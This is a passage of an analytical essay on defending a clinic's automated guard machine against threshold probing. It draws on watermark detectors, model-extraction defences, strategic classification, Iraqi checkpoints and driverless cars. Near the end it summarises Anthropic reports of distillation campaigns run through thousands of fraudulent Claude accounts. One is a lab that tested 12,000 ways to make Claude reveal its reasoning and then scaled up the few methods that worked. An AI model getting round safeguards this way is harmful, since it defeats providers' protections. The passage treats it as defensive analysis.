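
The clinic's threshold is a single number, though, and seven daily probes find it. A weekly redraw therefore does little to stop the search, but it does make the result go out of date. How much that matters depends on the time between mapping and attack. In computer security this may be a fraction of a second, since software can build the attack automatically as soon as the probe returns. Evans and his co-authors think few services could redraw before the attack arrives.

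Harassment is different because it goes on for months. Suppose the harassers learn on Sunday that the threshold is 70, and on Monday, after the redraw, they act at a score of 69. The chance that the new threshold is 69 or lower is 82 per cent, so they will probably meet force that day. They can map the new threshold with a halving search, but they would typically meet force three or four times while doing so, and would take those losses again every week. A redraw between mapping and use helps most against attackers like these, who need their knowledge to last and can't easily replace their losses. It helps little against someone who maps the threshold from Monday to Saturday and attacks on Sunday, unless he doesn't know when the next redraw is due.

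The owner could also redraw the trigger whenever something suspicious happens. Evans and his co-authors suggest this for servers, where a wrong guess often crashes the program, but they warn that an attacker may find probes that don't cause a redraw. They would also redraw it on a timer.

### Watermark detectors that answer at random

Watermark researchers tried randomized thresholds in the 1990s. Earlier detectors reported a watermark when a picture's match to it exceeded a fixed threshold, and that sharp cutoff let a pirate work out how each pixel affected the result.

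In *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a Philips patent that goes back to 1997, Linnartz, Maes and colleagues proposed randomizing a watermark detector's output near the detection boundary. The detector always reports a watermark when the match is above an upper threshold, never reports one when it is below a lower threshold, and gives a random result in between.

They anticipated two ways round this. If the detector simply tosses a coin anywhere in the band, a pirate who gradually spoils a marked picture gets his first "no watermark" soon after he enters the band, so he has found its upper end. They therefore let the probability of a positive answer rise smoothly with the match y, from the lower threshold y₁ to the upper threshold y₂, and found that this curve worked best:

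P = ½ − ½ × cos(π × (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)).

For a clinic with a band from 50 to 80, it gives a 7 per cent chance of force at a score of 55, 50 per cent at 65 and 93 per cent at 75. Visitors above 80 always meet force and those below 50 never do, which removes the accidents in the tail of the bell curve.

The pirate could also submit the same picture 100 times. If the detector found the watermark 90 times, he would know where the picture lay on the curve of detection probability. To prevent this, the patent's detector calculates a number from the picture and starts its random-number generator from that number, so the same picture always gets the same answer. That answer still has a 90 per cent chance of being "watermark found", but the pirate learns nothing more by resubmitting the picture. The patent claims that a randomized detector increases an attacker's work by "several orders of magnitude",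 but it reports no experiment.

Randomness reduces accuracy. Sethi and colleagues describe an early proposal in which classifiers would pick a label at random in proportion to their confidence, but this produced more mistakes even when nobody was attacking. They also cite later work in which a defender drew at random from a widely varied family of classifiers and lost little accuracy. In *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness against sensitivity analysis attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2006) proposed a randomized detector and acknowledged that it detected watermarks less well.

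*Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, by the same two researchers, quantifies a related trade-off. The designer deliberately gives the detector a slightly wrong statistical model of pictures, rather than randomizing it, to make its answers less informative to a pirate. The detector's probability of error is at most e^(−nβ), where n is the number of values in the signal and β measures how good the detector is. In their example, β falls from 0.00699 to 0.00658, which raises the limit on the error probability for a signal of 1,000 values from about 0.09 to 0.14 per cent. The Fisher information, which measures how much the pirate can learn about the watermark from each measurement, falls from 3,183 to about 411, so he needs nearly eight times as many measurements for the same precision. This trade-off is good for the defender, but a pirate with a computer and unlimited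 access to the detector can still make the extra measurements.

Randomization did not protect detectors for long. In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007), El Choubassi and Moulin reported a new attack that succeeded against randomized detectors. In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), they gave a general method that reduces a randomized detector to an equivalent deterministic one and attacks that instead. They had designed detectors with an enormous number of possible random states, but concluded that even these have the same weaknesses as their deterministic equivalents.

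The guard machine with a fresh threshold also has such an equivalent. The share of approaches that meet force is fixed at each score, and it is one half at 60. Someone who can average many responses can therefore treat the machine as having a fixed threshold of 60. The pirate can do this because he loses nothing by probing. The man at the gate needs dozens of approaches and several losses to find the same point, so the watermark result shows what a very patient adversary could do at the clinic, not what is likely to happen there.

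### The same answer to the same approach

An attacker can quickly defeat simple randomness by repeating a query. If a filter gives its true answer 80 per cent of the time and a false one otherwise, an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority gets the true answer 94 per cent of the time. Two papers from 2026 therefore reject randomness that changes with every query, and return to the Philips patent's idea of always giving the same answer to the same input.

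*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a defence for classifiers that return a numerical score with each label. An attacker can use that score to change a picture a little at a time, keeping the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The defence distorts the score in one of two ways, so that real progress sometimes looks like a setback. One version chooses between the two distortions at random for each query, and the other chooses based on the true score.

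Fu and his co-authors recommend the fixed version. Against the random one, an attacker can repeat a query until he sees two different numbers. The larger comes from the distortion that keeps scores in their true order, so he can follow it and ignore the other. They put the expected number of queries at five when the two distortions are equally likely, but the standard calculation gives three, one to see the first number and an average of two more to see the other.

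The researchers tried four attack tactics on three classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. The most effective tactic reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 2 and 15 per cent without a defence, and to between 61 and 81 per cent with the fixed version of the defence. The random version did almost exactly as well because none of the four tactics repeated a query, which its designers know can break it. A test of a randomized guard machine could be misleading in the same way if the testers never try the same approach twice.

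In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) try to stop customers from training a copy of a classifier on the probabilities it returns. Their defence distorts those probabilities as much as it can without changing the top label. In a test with small pictures in 100 categories, the copy's accuracy fell from 47 to 30 per cent, while the original's stayed the same. The distortion depends only on the picture and on hidden settings that never change, so submitting the same picture again reveals nothing new.

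Neither defence helps against someone who sees only the final label. Fu and colleagues say so about theirs, and Ullah and Khojasteh found that a copy trained on labels alone reached 47 per cent with or without the defence. This is a serious limit for the clinic, where the most important answer, force or no force, is a label. The lights and spoken warnings are more like scores, and the machine could blur them by starting them at points that vary consistently from one kind of approach to another. But warnings that come at odd moments are less useful to a confused visitor.

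Ullah and Khojasteh also tested a version that applies the full distortion to a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the pictures, even when this changes the label. The original classifier became 6.4 points less accurate, and a copy trained on its labels lost about 8.5 points. When the random group was larger, the original sometimes lost more accuracy than the copy. A company might accept losing 6.4 points to protect its product, but at the clinic those extra errors would be people the machine hurts by mistake or attackers it lets through.

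When the machine's answers are consistent, its mistakes also persist until the next draw. If it wrongly uses force on a patient because of how she moves with her walking frame, it will do so at every appointment. If it wrongly ignores a certain kind of attack, an adversary who stumbles on that gap can keep using it. Ullah and Khojasteh think customers would rather have persistent errors than answers that change from one query to the next. They argue that nobody can list the errors without access to the undefended classifier, but an adversary at the gate needs only one.

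Consistency is also harder to achieve outside software, because two walks to a door are never identical in the way two copies of a file can be. If the draw depends on the exact sensor readings, a slightly different step produces a new draw, and the adversary can average over many similar walks. (The pirate could do much the same by changing one pixel in each copy.) If the machine instead treats all fast walks at dusk as one case with a single threshold, he can stay within that case and find the threshold by binary search on his distance from the door. Groups of intermediate width might still require more probes than he can make, but nobody seems to have measured this for a physical system.

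The machine could instead group approaches by person and keep one threshold for each face. One man can then find only his own threshold, and his friends learn little about theirs from it. But the machine draws a new threshold for each new member of the group. If five of them each make one attempt that scores 70, the chance that at least one gets through is again 58 per cent.

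## Whether a rule on force may be secret or left to chance

Hiding or randomizing a threshold prevents patients and couriers, as well as harassers, from knowing what will trigger a response. Even if this hinders probing, the owner still has to show that it is fair to the patients and couriers.

The case for a secret threshold rests on three claims. The first is that an adversary gains by knowing the threshold. The second is that honest people don't need to know it, because they never come near it. The third is that a court or an inspector can check the rule in private, so secrecy doesn't leave the owner free to do as he likes. Governments reason this way about air defence. According to LBC's *Drones are probing Europe's skies, and Britain could be next*, RAF jets at Lossiemouth had responded to at least 76 callouts since 2018. The defence ministry refused to explain 35 of them, saying that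 disclosure would "compromise" air defence and national security.

The claim about adversaries is true of the clinic, since harassers who know that the threshold is 70 can do harm that scores 69 every morning. But secrecy only delays them. A halving search finds the number in seven probes, and people can also pool what they learn. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that gathered data from the public to work out the secret credit-scoring formula of the company SCHUFA. After the harassers have finished probing, secrecy hides the threshold only from people who never tried to find it.

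### Civilians shot at checkpoints in Iraq

The claim that honest people don't need to know what will get them shot at is hard to defend in the case of American checkpoints in Iraq. Soldiers there followed an exception rule called escalation of force. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) says they began with horns, lights, flares and flash-bang devices. If those failed, they could fire warning shots, then shoot at the tyres and engine, and as a last resort aim at the driver. Someone driving home at dusk had seconds to work out that a flare was meant for him and how to respond.

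US military logs record 22 civilian deaths in checkpoint shootings in 2004 and nearly 300 in 2005. Truthout's *Hundreds of Civilians Gunned Down at Checkpoints*, a reprint of the Bureau's report, adds that the logs also record the deaths of 120 insurgents and at least 30 children. US officials said the shootings were almost always mistakes involving confused drivers who hadn't responded to warnings, according to a news report quoted by Daily Kos, a partisan blog.

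Macdonald (2006), a Reuters correspondent in Baghdad, obtained military figures showing that soldiers killed about seven Iraqi civilians a week in 2005, four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. A military intelligence source said there were about 4,000 incidents in 2005, and that fewer than 2 per cent involved a real threat. Macdonald could not confirm this. If the source was right, soldiers warned or fired at people who posed no threat more than 3,900 times that year.

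Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq in January 2006, wanted fewer shootings partly for military reasons. "Every time we do this we're creating more people that shoot at us," he said in Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). That April he ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty. The army also tried harder to tell Iraqis how checkpoints worked, retrained its soldiers, and gave them lasers that could get a driver's attention without gunfire.

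Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from clearer warnings, because the army changed several things at once and deaths had already fallen by almost half before the April order. The improvement may also have been smaller than it appears. Macdonald reports a week in June 2006 with only one injury nationwide, but Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, which summarises research by Thomas Gregory, gives an average of one civilian killed or injured a day in 2006 and 2007. Either that week was unusually good or the military undercounted casualties.

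Explaining the procedures to civilians was evidently not enough, since Macdonald notes that the shootings had continued despite repeated attempts. Human Rights Watch had criticised the army for neglecting basic precautions. According to Global Policy Forum, human rights organisations asked for prominent signs in Arabic, speed bumps, rubber cones and bright lights at a distance from the checkpoint. None of these would have revealed to a car bomber the distance at which soldiers open fire. Honest drivers needed an instruction that they would notice in time and that would keep them safe if they obeyed it.

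A visitor to the clinic likewise needs to know that the machine won't hurt him if he stands still when it speaks to him, but he doesn't need to know the number 70. Harassers would learn this too and could stand still in the doorway all morning, but the owner can call the police.

The comparison with Iraq has limits. The soldiers feared car bombs, and a car can cover the distance in seconds, while someone on foot has time to stop. But a clinic receives deaf, confused or pained visitors more often than most places do, and some of them won't understand even a clear spoken warning.

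### Loan applicants who guess wrongly

Research on strategic classification gives another reason to doubt that secrecy is harmless to honest people. The field studies how people change their details or behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants must guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, the lender makes more mistakes by hiding its rule.

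A slightly wrong guess about a rule can do a lot of damage. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 70, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points if they think it will get them the loan. If they know the rule, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets the loan. If they all believe the cutoff is 69, those who start between 50 and 69 stop at 69, and the lender refuses them all because of a one-point error. The lender also suffers if it set the cutoff that high because it expected creditworthy applicants to raise their scores.

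Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and led it to refuse roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under an open rule. Accuracy was still about 4 points lower when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. People with few contacts on the site's social network did worst. One woman would have got her loan if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she altered her details and was turned down.

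These results apply to a lender who designs a rule for well-informed applicants and then hides it. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a rule sometimes reduces errors, and that a lender who could predict the applicants' guesses could account for them.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines a related case, in which people know only the rules used in the past. Hiding the current rule may then bring no benefit and can greatly raise the limit on how many mistakes the decision-maker makes. In one result the limit rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how long people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. Visitors to a clinic that changes its threshold every Monday would be in a similar position, since they could rely only on what they knew from earlier weeks.

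An owner can also disclose part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that in some cases the decision-maker does best by naming a set of possible rules that includes the real one. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes designing the rule and the published set together, with the set giving, for example, a range for each of the rule's settings. The clinic's owner could describe the kinds of behaviour that score below 50, promise that the machine never uses force against them, and not disclose how it responds to scores between 50 and 70. Visitors would have a guarantee they could use, and harassers who didn't probe could safely do only 49 points of harm instead of 69.

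The figures for loan applicants don't apply to the clinic's visitors, who want to stay below a threshold rather than cross it. Most visitors score close to 0, so they don't need to guess where the threshold is. Secrecy is a problem for the few who come near it without meaning any harm, such as a man in a psychotic episode or a father sprinting after a toddler. Their mistakes are also harder to put right than those of a refused loan applicant, who can apply again next month.

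### Oversight behind closed doors

The Iraqi checkpoints provide some evidence that private oversight can work. Chiarelli's investigations were internal, and deaths fell while he was tightening procedures. But Macdonald writes that officers had earlier insisted that nobody compiled figures on these shootings, although commanders had been tracking them since July 2005. In the Los Angeles Times article *Aiming for a More Subtle Fighting Force*, Chiarelli said that Iraqi casualties caused by the US military had halved in two months, but he declined to give numbers that anyone could check.

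*Documents received from the Department of the Army*, which the American civil-liberties group ACLU obtained through a freedom-of-information request, shows how an internal investigation can go wrong. In one file, an army patrol found an Iraqi man dead in a car with a bullet wound to the head. The investigating officer concluded in a typed statement that the soldiers had acted within the rules of engagement, but a handwritten statement on the same page read, "Proper escalation of force not used." Nobody had taken statements from Iraqi witnesses. A single file doesn't show how common this was, but outsiders could discover the contradiction only because the army had to release the page.

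Private oversight of a guard machine would be easier in one respect, because the machine can record every score and response, including those from encounters in which nobody got hurt. An independent inspector could read those records and interview the people the machine encountered. But a visitor with a broken arm can hardly argue that a threshold of 70 was too low if nobody will tell her the number. A court could let her lawyer see it on condition that he kept it secret, but he would then have to argue part of her case without discussing it with her.

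### One rule for the public and another for officials

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen develops a theory of rules that officials know and the public doesn't. He begins with the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that "Let no man steal" is a different law from the one that instructs a judge to hang convicted thieves, because the two address different people. Dan-Cohen calls the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. He then imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules meant for it, and calls this acoustic separation.

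His main example is duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime because another person threatens him. Excusing such people may weaken the resolve of others who could have resisted, but if the law doesn't excuse them, judges must punish people for giving in to pressure the judges themselves might not have resisted. Acoustic separation removes this conflict because the public hears only that robbery is a crime, while judges hear that they should not punish a man who robbed a shop because someone held a gun to his head.

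Dan-Cohen thinks that many real societies have something close to soundproof rooms, since most people never read court judgments. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), a blog that explains such ideas to law students, describes how judges could use this by declaring in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excusing some ignorant defendants in language that only lawyers follow. Dan-Cohen doesn't endorse the practice. He concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law, but that this leaves a moral dilemma unresolved.

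The clinic could similarly post a sign telling visitors to keep their distance from patients and to stop when the machine speaks, while the machine has a separate, hidden rule about when to use force.

The main objection is that people are entitled to know in advance what will bring force against them, so that they can avoid it and argue about whether the rule is right. Immanuel Kant proposed a strict test in 1795, that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. The test makes more sense when applied to the owner's policy than to the exact threshold. A threshold of 70 seems to fail because harassers would exploit it once it was announced, but the combination of a safe would fail in the same way, and nobody thinks it wrong to keep that secret. The owner can announce that the exact threshold is secret, why it is secret and who inspects it,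 and the policy will work as well as before.

Fair notice is harder to satisfy, and it depends on whether the published rule or the hidden one is stricter. Police can publish a speed limit without saying how far above it a camera is set, because a driver who keeps to the limit never gets a fine. Similarly, if the clinic's machine responds only to conduct that the sign forbids, the hidden rule can only spare people who break the published one. But if the machine also uses force against conduct that the sign allows, such as running to the door with a hand inside a jacket, it will hurt people who obeyed the sign.

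Dan-Cohen's defence of acoustic separation doesn't cover that second case. He points out that a defendant who escapes punishment under a lenient hidden rule is unlikely to complain that he had expected to be punished. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* holds that fair warning matters little for excuses. Unlike the duress exception, which spares a defendant punishment, the clinic's exception permits a machine to injure somebody, and that person could complain.

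Leniency can also let down people who were relying on the machine to protect them. A patient who reads the sign may leave her brother at home because she expects the machine to step in if three men surround her.

The separation also does not last. In a footnote, Dan-Cohen asks whether the public could guess the officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions, as a prober does. Someone would have to follow the courts for years to learn how judges treat duress this way, but the harassers can learn within a week how lenient the machine is.

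### Leaving force to chance

Under the bell-curve design, which draws a new threshold for every encounter, a harmless visitor with a score of 45 would face force 6.7 per cent of the time. Over ten appointments, she would have about an even chance of facing it at least once.

A random threshold has some advantages. Everyone who behaves the same way faces the same risk, and no guard with a grudge can change it. Human guards also make mistakes, perhaps more often than one time in fifteen when they are frightened. If the random threshold drives the harassers away, the visitor might be safer overall than before.

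But self-defence justifies force only when it is needed. The visitor is no more dangerous on the day the machine draws 44 than on the day it draws 60. If it was safe to let her in on the other fourteen visits, hurting her on the fifteenth protects nobody from her. The owner could justify it only as a way to keep other people uncertain.

Lotteries are fair when somebody has to lose. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, tossing a coin treats them as equals. But nobody has to be injured at the clinic's door, so there is no unavoidable harm to share out. The comparison with human error doesn't help the owner much either, because he chose a design that includes the 6.7 per cent, whereas he can try to fix a camera that mistakes walking frames for weapons.

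The owner could instead randomize only the decision to hold back. When the score is above 70 and force is justified, the machine might still hold back one time in five. Nobody would suffer force without good reason, but one victim in five would get no help. If waiting is safe, for example because the attacker is still behind a locked door, the machine should wait every time. Otherwise, holding back at random puts the victim at risk.

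Chance is easier to defend when the response is mild. The table compares what an owner might leave to it.

| Left to chance | What it does to a harmless visitor | What it does to a prober |
|---|---|---|
| Force | May injure her | Hides the next threshold but not the average |
| A bag search | Takes a minute and may embarrass her | Deters him from carrying anything he shouldn't |
| Extra warnings | Startles her, and teaches her to ignore warnings | Blurs the point at which real warnings start |
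| Calling a human guard | Leads to a short conversation | Puts a witness in front of him at times he can't predict |

Suppose the machine calls a human guard to one approach in ten, whatever the score. A harasser who comes 20 times then has an 88 per cent chance of meeting the guard at least once. These random calls don't change the threshold for force, so he can still find it, but they make the search and the harassment less comfortable for him. If the machine calls the guard to a patient by mistake, the guard can apologise.

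The owner should only add warnings at random, never leave them out, because a confused visitor may depend on the one that didn't come.

### Cars that always give way

Some researchers on driverless cars have argued that a machine that is always gentle can't do its job. Engineers commonly program these cars to stop for anyone in front of them. Once pedestrians realise this, they can step out whenever they like, and in a busy street the car may hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

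*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) uses a series of games of chicken to model a pedestrian and a car approaching the same spot. At each step, both choose to go slow or fast. Whoever slows down loses time, and if neither does, they collide. In the solution, each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. Under this model, the best strategy for both sides therefore includes some chance of a collision when the car's position is the only signal of its intentions.

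The reason is easier to see with a single decision. Suppose waiting for the car costs a pedestrian 2 seconds, and she would give up C seconds of her time to avoid whatever happens if the car doesn't stop. If the car refuses to stop with probability q, stepping out costs her q × C seconds on average. She does better to wait if

q > 2/C.

If she would give a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit, the car has to refuse only about once in 500,000 times. If the risk is only a near miss, which she would give 100 seconds to avoid, the car has to refuse about once in 50 times.

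Under the formula, a milder penalty can also replace the collision if it comes more often, as Camara and Fox (2022) point out in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. They write that a car does need a small chance of a collision if it can only drive on or give way, but it could instead be allowed to drive uncomfortably close, for example. They also mention Chinese cities that have reportedly used face recognition to fine jaywalkers, shown their pictures on screens or sprayed them with water.

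Camara and Fox worry that if a programmer deliberately builds in a small chance of killing someone, the law might treat a resulting death as murder instead of an accident, because it was planned. They find almost no precedent for engineers deliberately harming members of the public, and say it is unclear whether even the small penalties are legal. A car that frightens people who step into the road will also frighten someone who has fallen there. In Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked the public in 2018 about letting driverless cars edge through pedestrians. London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*, which reposts a Forbes article, quotes the consultation, which described such measures as "controversial" and said the lawyers had not yet reached a conclusion.

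*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) suggests other remedies that don't involve the car, namely barriers at crossings, fines, and rules that no longer give pedestrians priority. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of his model, Adam Millard-Ball also predicts that pedestrians will act with impunity, but he thinks this may encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. Whether pedestrians are exploiting the cars depends on who should have priority on the road.

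Experiments provide only limited support for the idea that cars need a threat. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car that punished bullies in the way least harmful to itself. This discouraged human drivers from bullying it. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the first test of the chicken model with a real vehicle. Soni and Fox asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, the walkers took tiny steps to match, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment.

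People gave way more often as they got closer to the vehicle, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they would give up only 3 seconds to avoid the penalty, whereas Soni and Fox would have expected millions of seconds for a real collision. The walkers may have disliked near misses or trusted the passenger to stop in time. Soni and Fox didn't test a vehicle that always gave way, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat made any difference.

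The passenger made three emergency stops. Each time, the walker said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These people were probing an exception rule and had nothing to gain except learning how the passenger would respond.

Companies have meanwhile made their cars less timid. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a Washington Post journalist's account of more than a dozen times when Waymo's driverless taxis drove past as he tried to cross. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo manager says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A pedestrian in the same article was startled when a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, and guessed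 that somebody had changed the program. Nobody had told him about the change, which was meant to help the cars make progress.

The argument for occasionally using force below the threshold is weaker at the clinic than on the road. Harassers who stay at 65 do exploit a machine that never uses force below 70, but they come back every morning, whereas a pedestrian crosses once and disappears. The owner can therefore find out who the harassers are and ask a court to fine them or ban them from the street. If the penalty follows every time, it only has to outweigh what they gain from a morning's harassment, so the machine doesn't need to use force at random. The penalty also has to be public, because it can't deter people who haven't heard of it, and announcing a fine doesn't reveal when the machine uses force.

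## Limiting how many probes an adversary can make

A court order that keeps a harasser off the clinic's street also stops him from probing the machine, because he can't do it from home. Online services similarly use rate limits, which cap how many queries a customer can make, or how many informative answers he can get, in a given time.

The owner of a system can limit who has access to it, how many responses it gives, or how much information each response contains. A website can easily do all three, for instance by closing a customer's account, answering only 100 of his queries a day, or returning a label without a confidence value. The owner of a machine that protects people in emergencies has much less freedom. A court can order a man to stay away from a clinic that the machine guards, but the machine must still protect him if he runs there with somebody chasing him. It also can't stop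 responding after a set number of emergencies. Limiting the information in each response is safer, although people need some of that information as a warning.

### Using up a capped response

A limit on how often the machine can use force is meant to stop an adversary from learning about it, but it also lets him use up the machine's responses before he attacks. Suppose the owner, tired of staged fights, sets the machine to use force at most twice a night. A rival who finds out sends accomplices to stage fights at ten and eleven. At midnight he attacks a patient, and the machine does nothing.

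Setting the limit per person instead of per night doesn't solve this. If the machine uses force against the same man at most twice, he has nothing to fear from it after the second time. If it comes to the same patient's aid at most twice, the harassers can pretend to attack her twice and then attack her for real.

A machine that responds less readily after false alarms has the same weakness. Suppose the clinic has one real emergency a month and the harassers stage nine more. Only one incident in ten is now real, but patients are in as much danger as before. If the machine ignores all ten, it avoids nine unnecessary responses but leaves one victim without help.

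*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that limits on access to a model have to balance security against usability. Poor usability in a commercial model annoys customers, who can try again the next day, but at the clinic it could mean that the machine observes a stabbing without intervening.

### Four identities or 25,000

The owner can still limit approaches that aren't emergencies. Suppose the police permanently ban anyone who has twice approached the machine in a threatening manner. Each person then gets only two probes. A binary search for the threshold takes seven, so four people can complete it if they share their results and the machine scores them alike.

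More complicated tasks need far more identities. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an attacker who submits ordinary pictures to a classifier until it makes a mistake, then submits that picture repeatedly. If the classifier gets 2 per cent of pictures wrong, he needs 50 attempts on average to find a mistake. Copying a whole classifier takes even more queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists how many queries various published attacks use. The table shows how many identities each task would take if each identity could make only two probes.

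| Task | Probes | Identities |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clinic's threshold | 7 | 4 |
| Find one mistake in a classifier that gets 2 per cent of pictures wrong | 50 on average | 25 |
| Copy an image classifier by asking about unrelated photographs | Up to 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Copy one by asking only about artificial images | 2 to 20 million | 1 to 10 million |

Limiting probes helps more when the rule is more complex. A harasser could get three friends to walk up to a clinic to test a simple rule, but not the 25,000 people that a complex one might require. Limits help less against harassers who only want to get around the rule, because they don't need to map it.

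A cap that resets is weaker because it only slows the search. If the police allow each person two such approaches a week, one man can finish his seven probes at the start of the fourth week. The owner could also change the threshold every Monday. With two probes, a man working alone could then only narrow the hundred positions to 25 before the threshold changed. Four people working together would still find it within the week, because they would have eight probes between them.

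### Companies with thousands of accounts

An adversary on the internet may well be able to find 25,000 identities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described how three Chinese AI companies had copied the abilities of its Claude models by training their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. The companies used firms that resell access to Claude. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

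Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 per account. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have hindered those accounts, but not the ones that Moonshot, another Chinese company, allegedly used. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so any cap low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary customers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated campaigns spread over 50 accounts, each sending as many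 queries as a typical user. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of them. To catch such campaigns, a provider would have to recognise that the accounts belong together.

One episode in the September report closely resembles the search for a trigger. An unnamed laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude refused the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few methods that had worked. If each identity had been limited to two attempts, the test alone would have needed more than 6,000 accounts.

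All these figures come from a company that competes with those it accuses. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the distillation figures as Anthropic's claims and says that Alibaba did not immediately respond. Outsiders can't check the attributions, but it is easier to believe that one organisation can operate thousands of accounts, which is the claim that matters here. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* that stopping the practice completely is very hard but that slowing it down is worth the effort.

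Slowing down the copying of a large model is worthwhile because it takes millions of answers. Slowing a search that needs seven probes achieves much less. However, sending more people to probe a clinic gate is harder than creating more fake online accounts, which are cheap and anonymous. Each extra person has to turn up, may get hurt and may later talk to the police.

### Charging for each query

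A service can require computing time for each query instead of capping the number of queries. In a scheme by Dziedzic and his co-authors, the customer's computer must solve a puzzle, called a proof of work, before it can read each answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer must find an ending that makes a standard scrambling function turn the whole string into a binary number starting with k zeros. Finding one takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check the result in one attempt. The server requires more zeros from customers whose queries have revealed unusually much about its training data.

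This worked well against crude attacks. An attacker who tried to copy a classifier of handwritten digits by querying it with 10,000 unrelated photographs needed nearly six hours instead of 74 seconds, while an ordinary customer making the same number of queries waited only ten seconds longer than before. But the defence barely slowed an attacker who had real pictures of digits. His 8,000 queries took 67 seconds instead of 59, and his copy was right 99.5 per cent of the time. The puzzles take longer to solve when queries look unusual, and there is nothing very unusual about a man who probes the clinic by walking to the door a little faster each day.

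Splitting queries among several accounts can also undermine a work requirement that rises with use. Suppose an account's first probe requires one minute of work and each further probe requires twice as much as the last. One person making seven probes must do 127 minutes of work, but four people who split the probes among their own accounts do only 10 minutes in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the work required for each query on what it reveals, whoever sends it, so that extra accounts don't reduce the total. They left testing this idea to future work.

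Setting the same puzzle for every query avoids the problem of splitting, but the puzzle has to be short enough for everybody. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a test for keeping bots off websites that includes a puzzle lasting one or two seconds. At 1.5 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take one computer about 21 hours, or a thousand hijacked computers 75 seconds. The puzzle would not hinder someone looking for a single threshold, because seven answers would take one computer only about ten seconds.

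*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) gives the attacker two budgets, one for queries and one for different prompts. It doesn't count computing on his own machines, since the provider has no control over it. The distinction between the two budgets is useful at the clinic, where a man might be able to make 50 approaches but have the people and props for only three kinds of scene. He could then learn a lot about those three but nothing about the rest of the rule.

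### What a probe costs at the gate

A guard machine can't require somebody who is bleeding to solve a puzzle first, but probing it in person is already risky. Goodfellow imagines an intruder who wears specially patterned glasses to fool the face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. If he tests the glasses there, the guard may arrest him, and the risk grows if he keeps returning in different pairs. Goodfellow expects this to discourage him, unless he can buy the same system and test the glasses at home. He contrasts the intruder with someone trying to get a fake image past a detector, who can upload as many versions as he likes from anonymous accounts.

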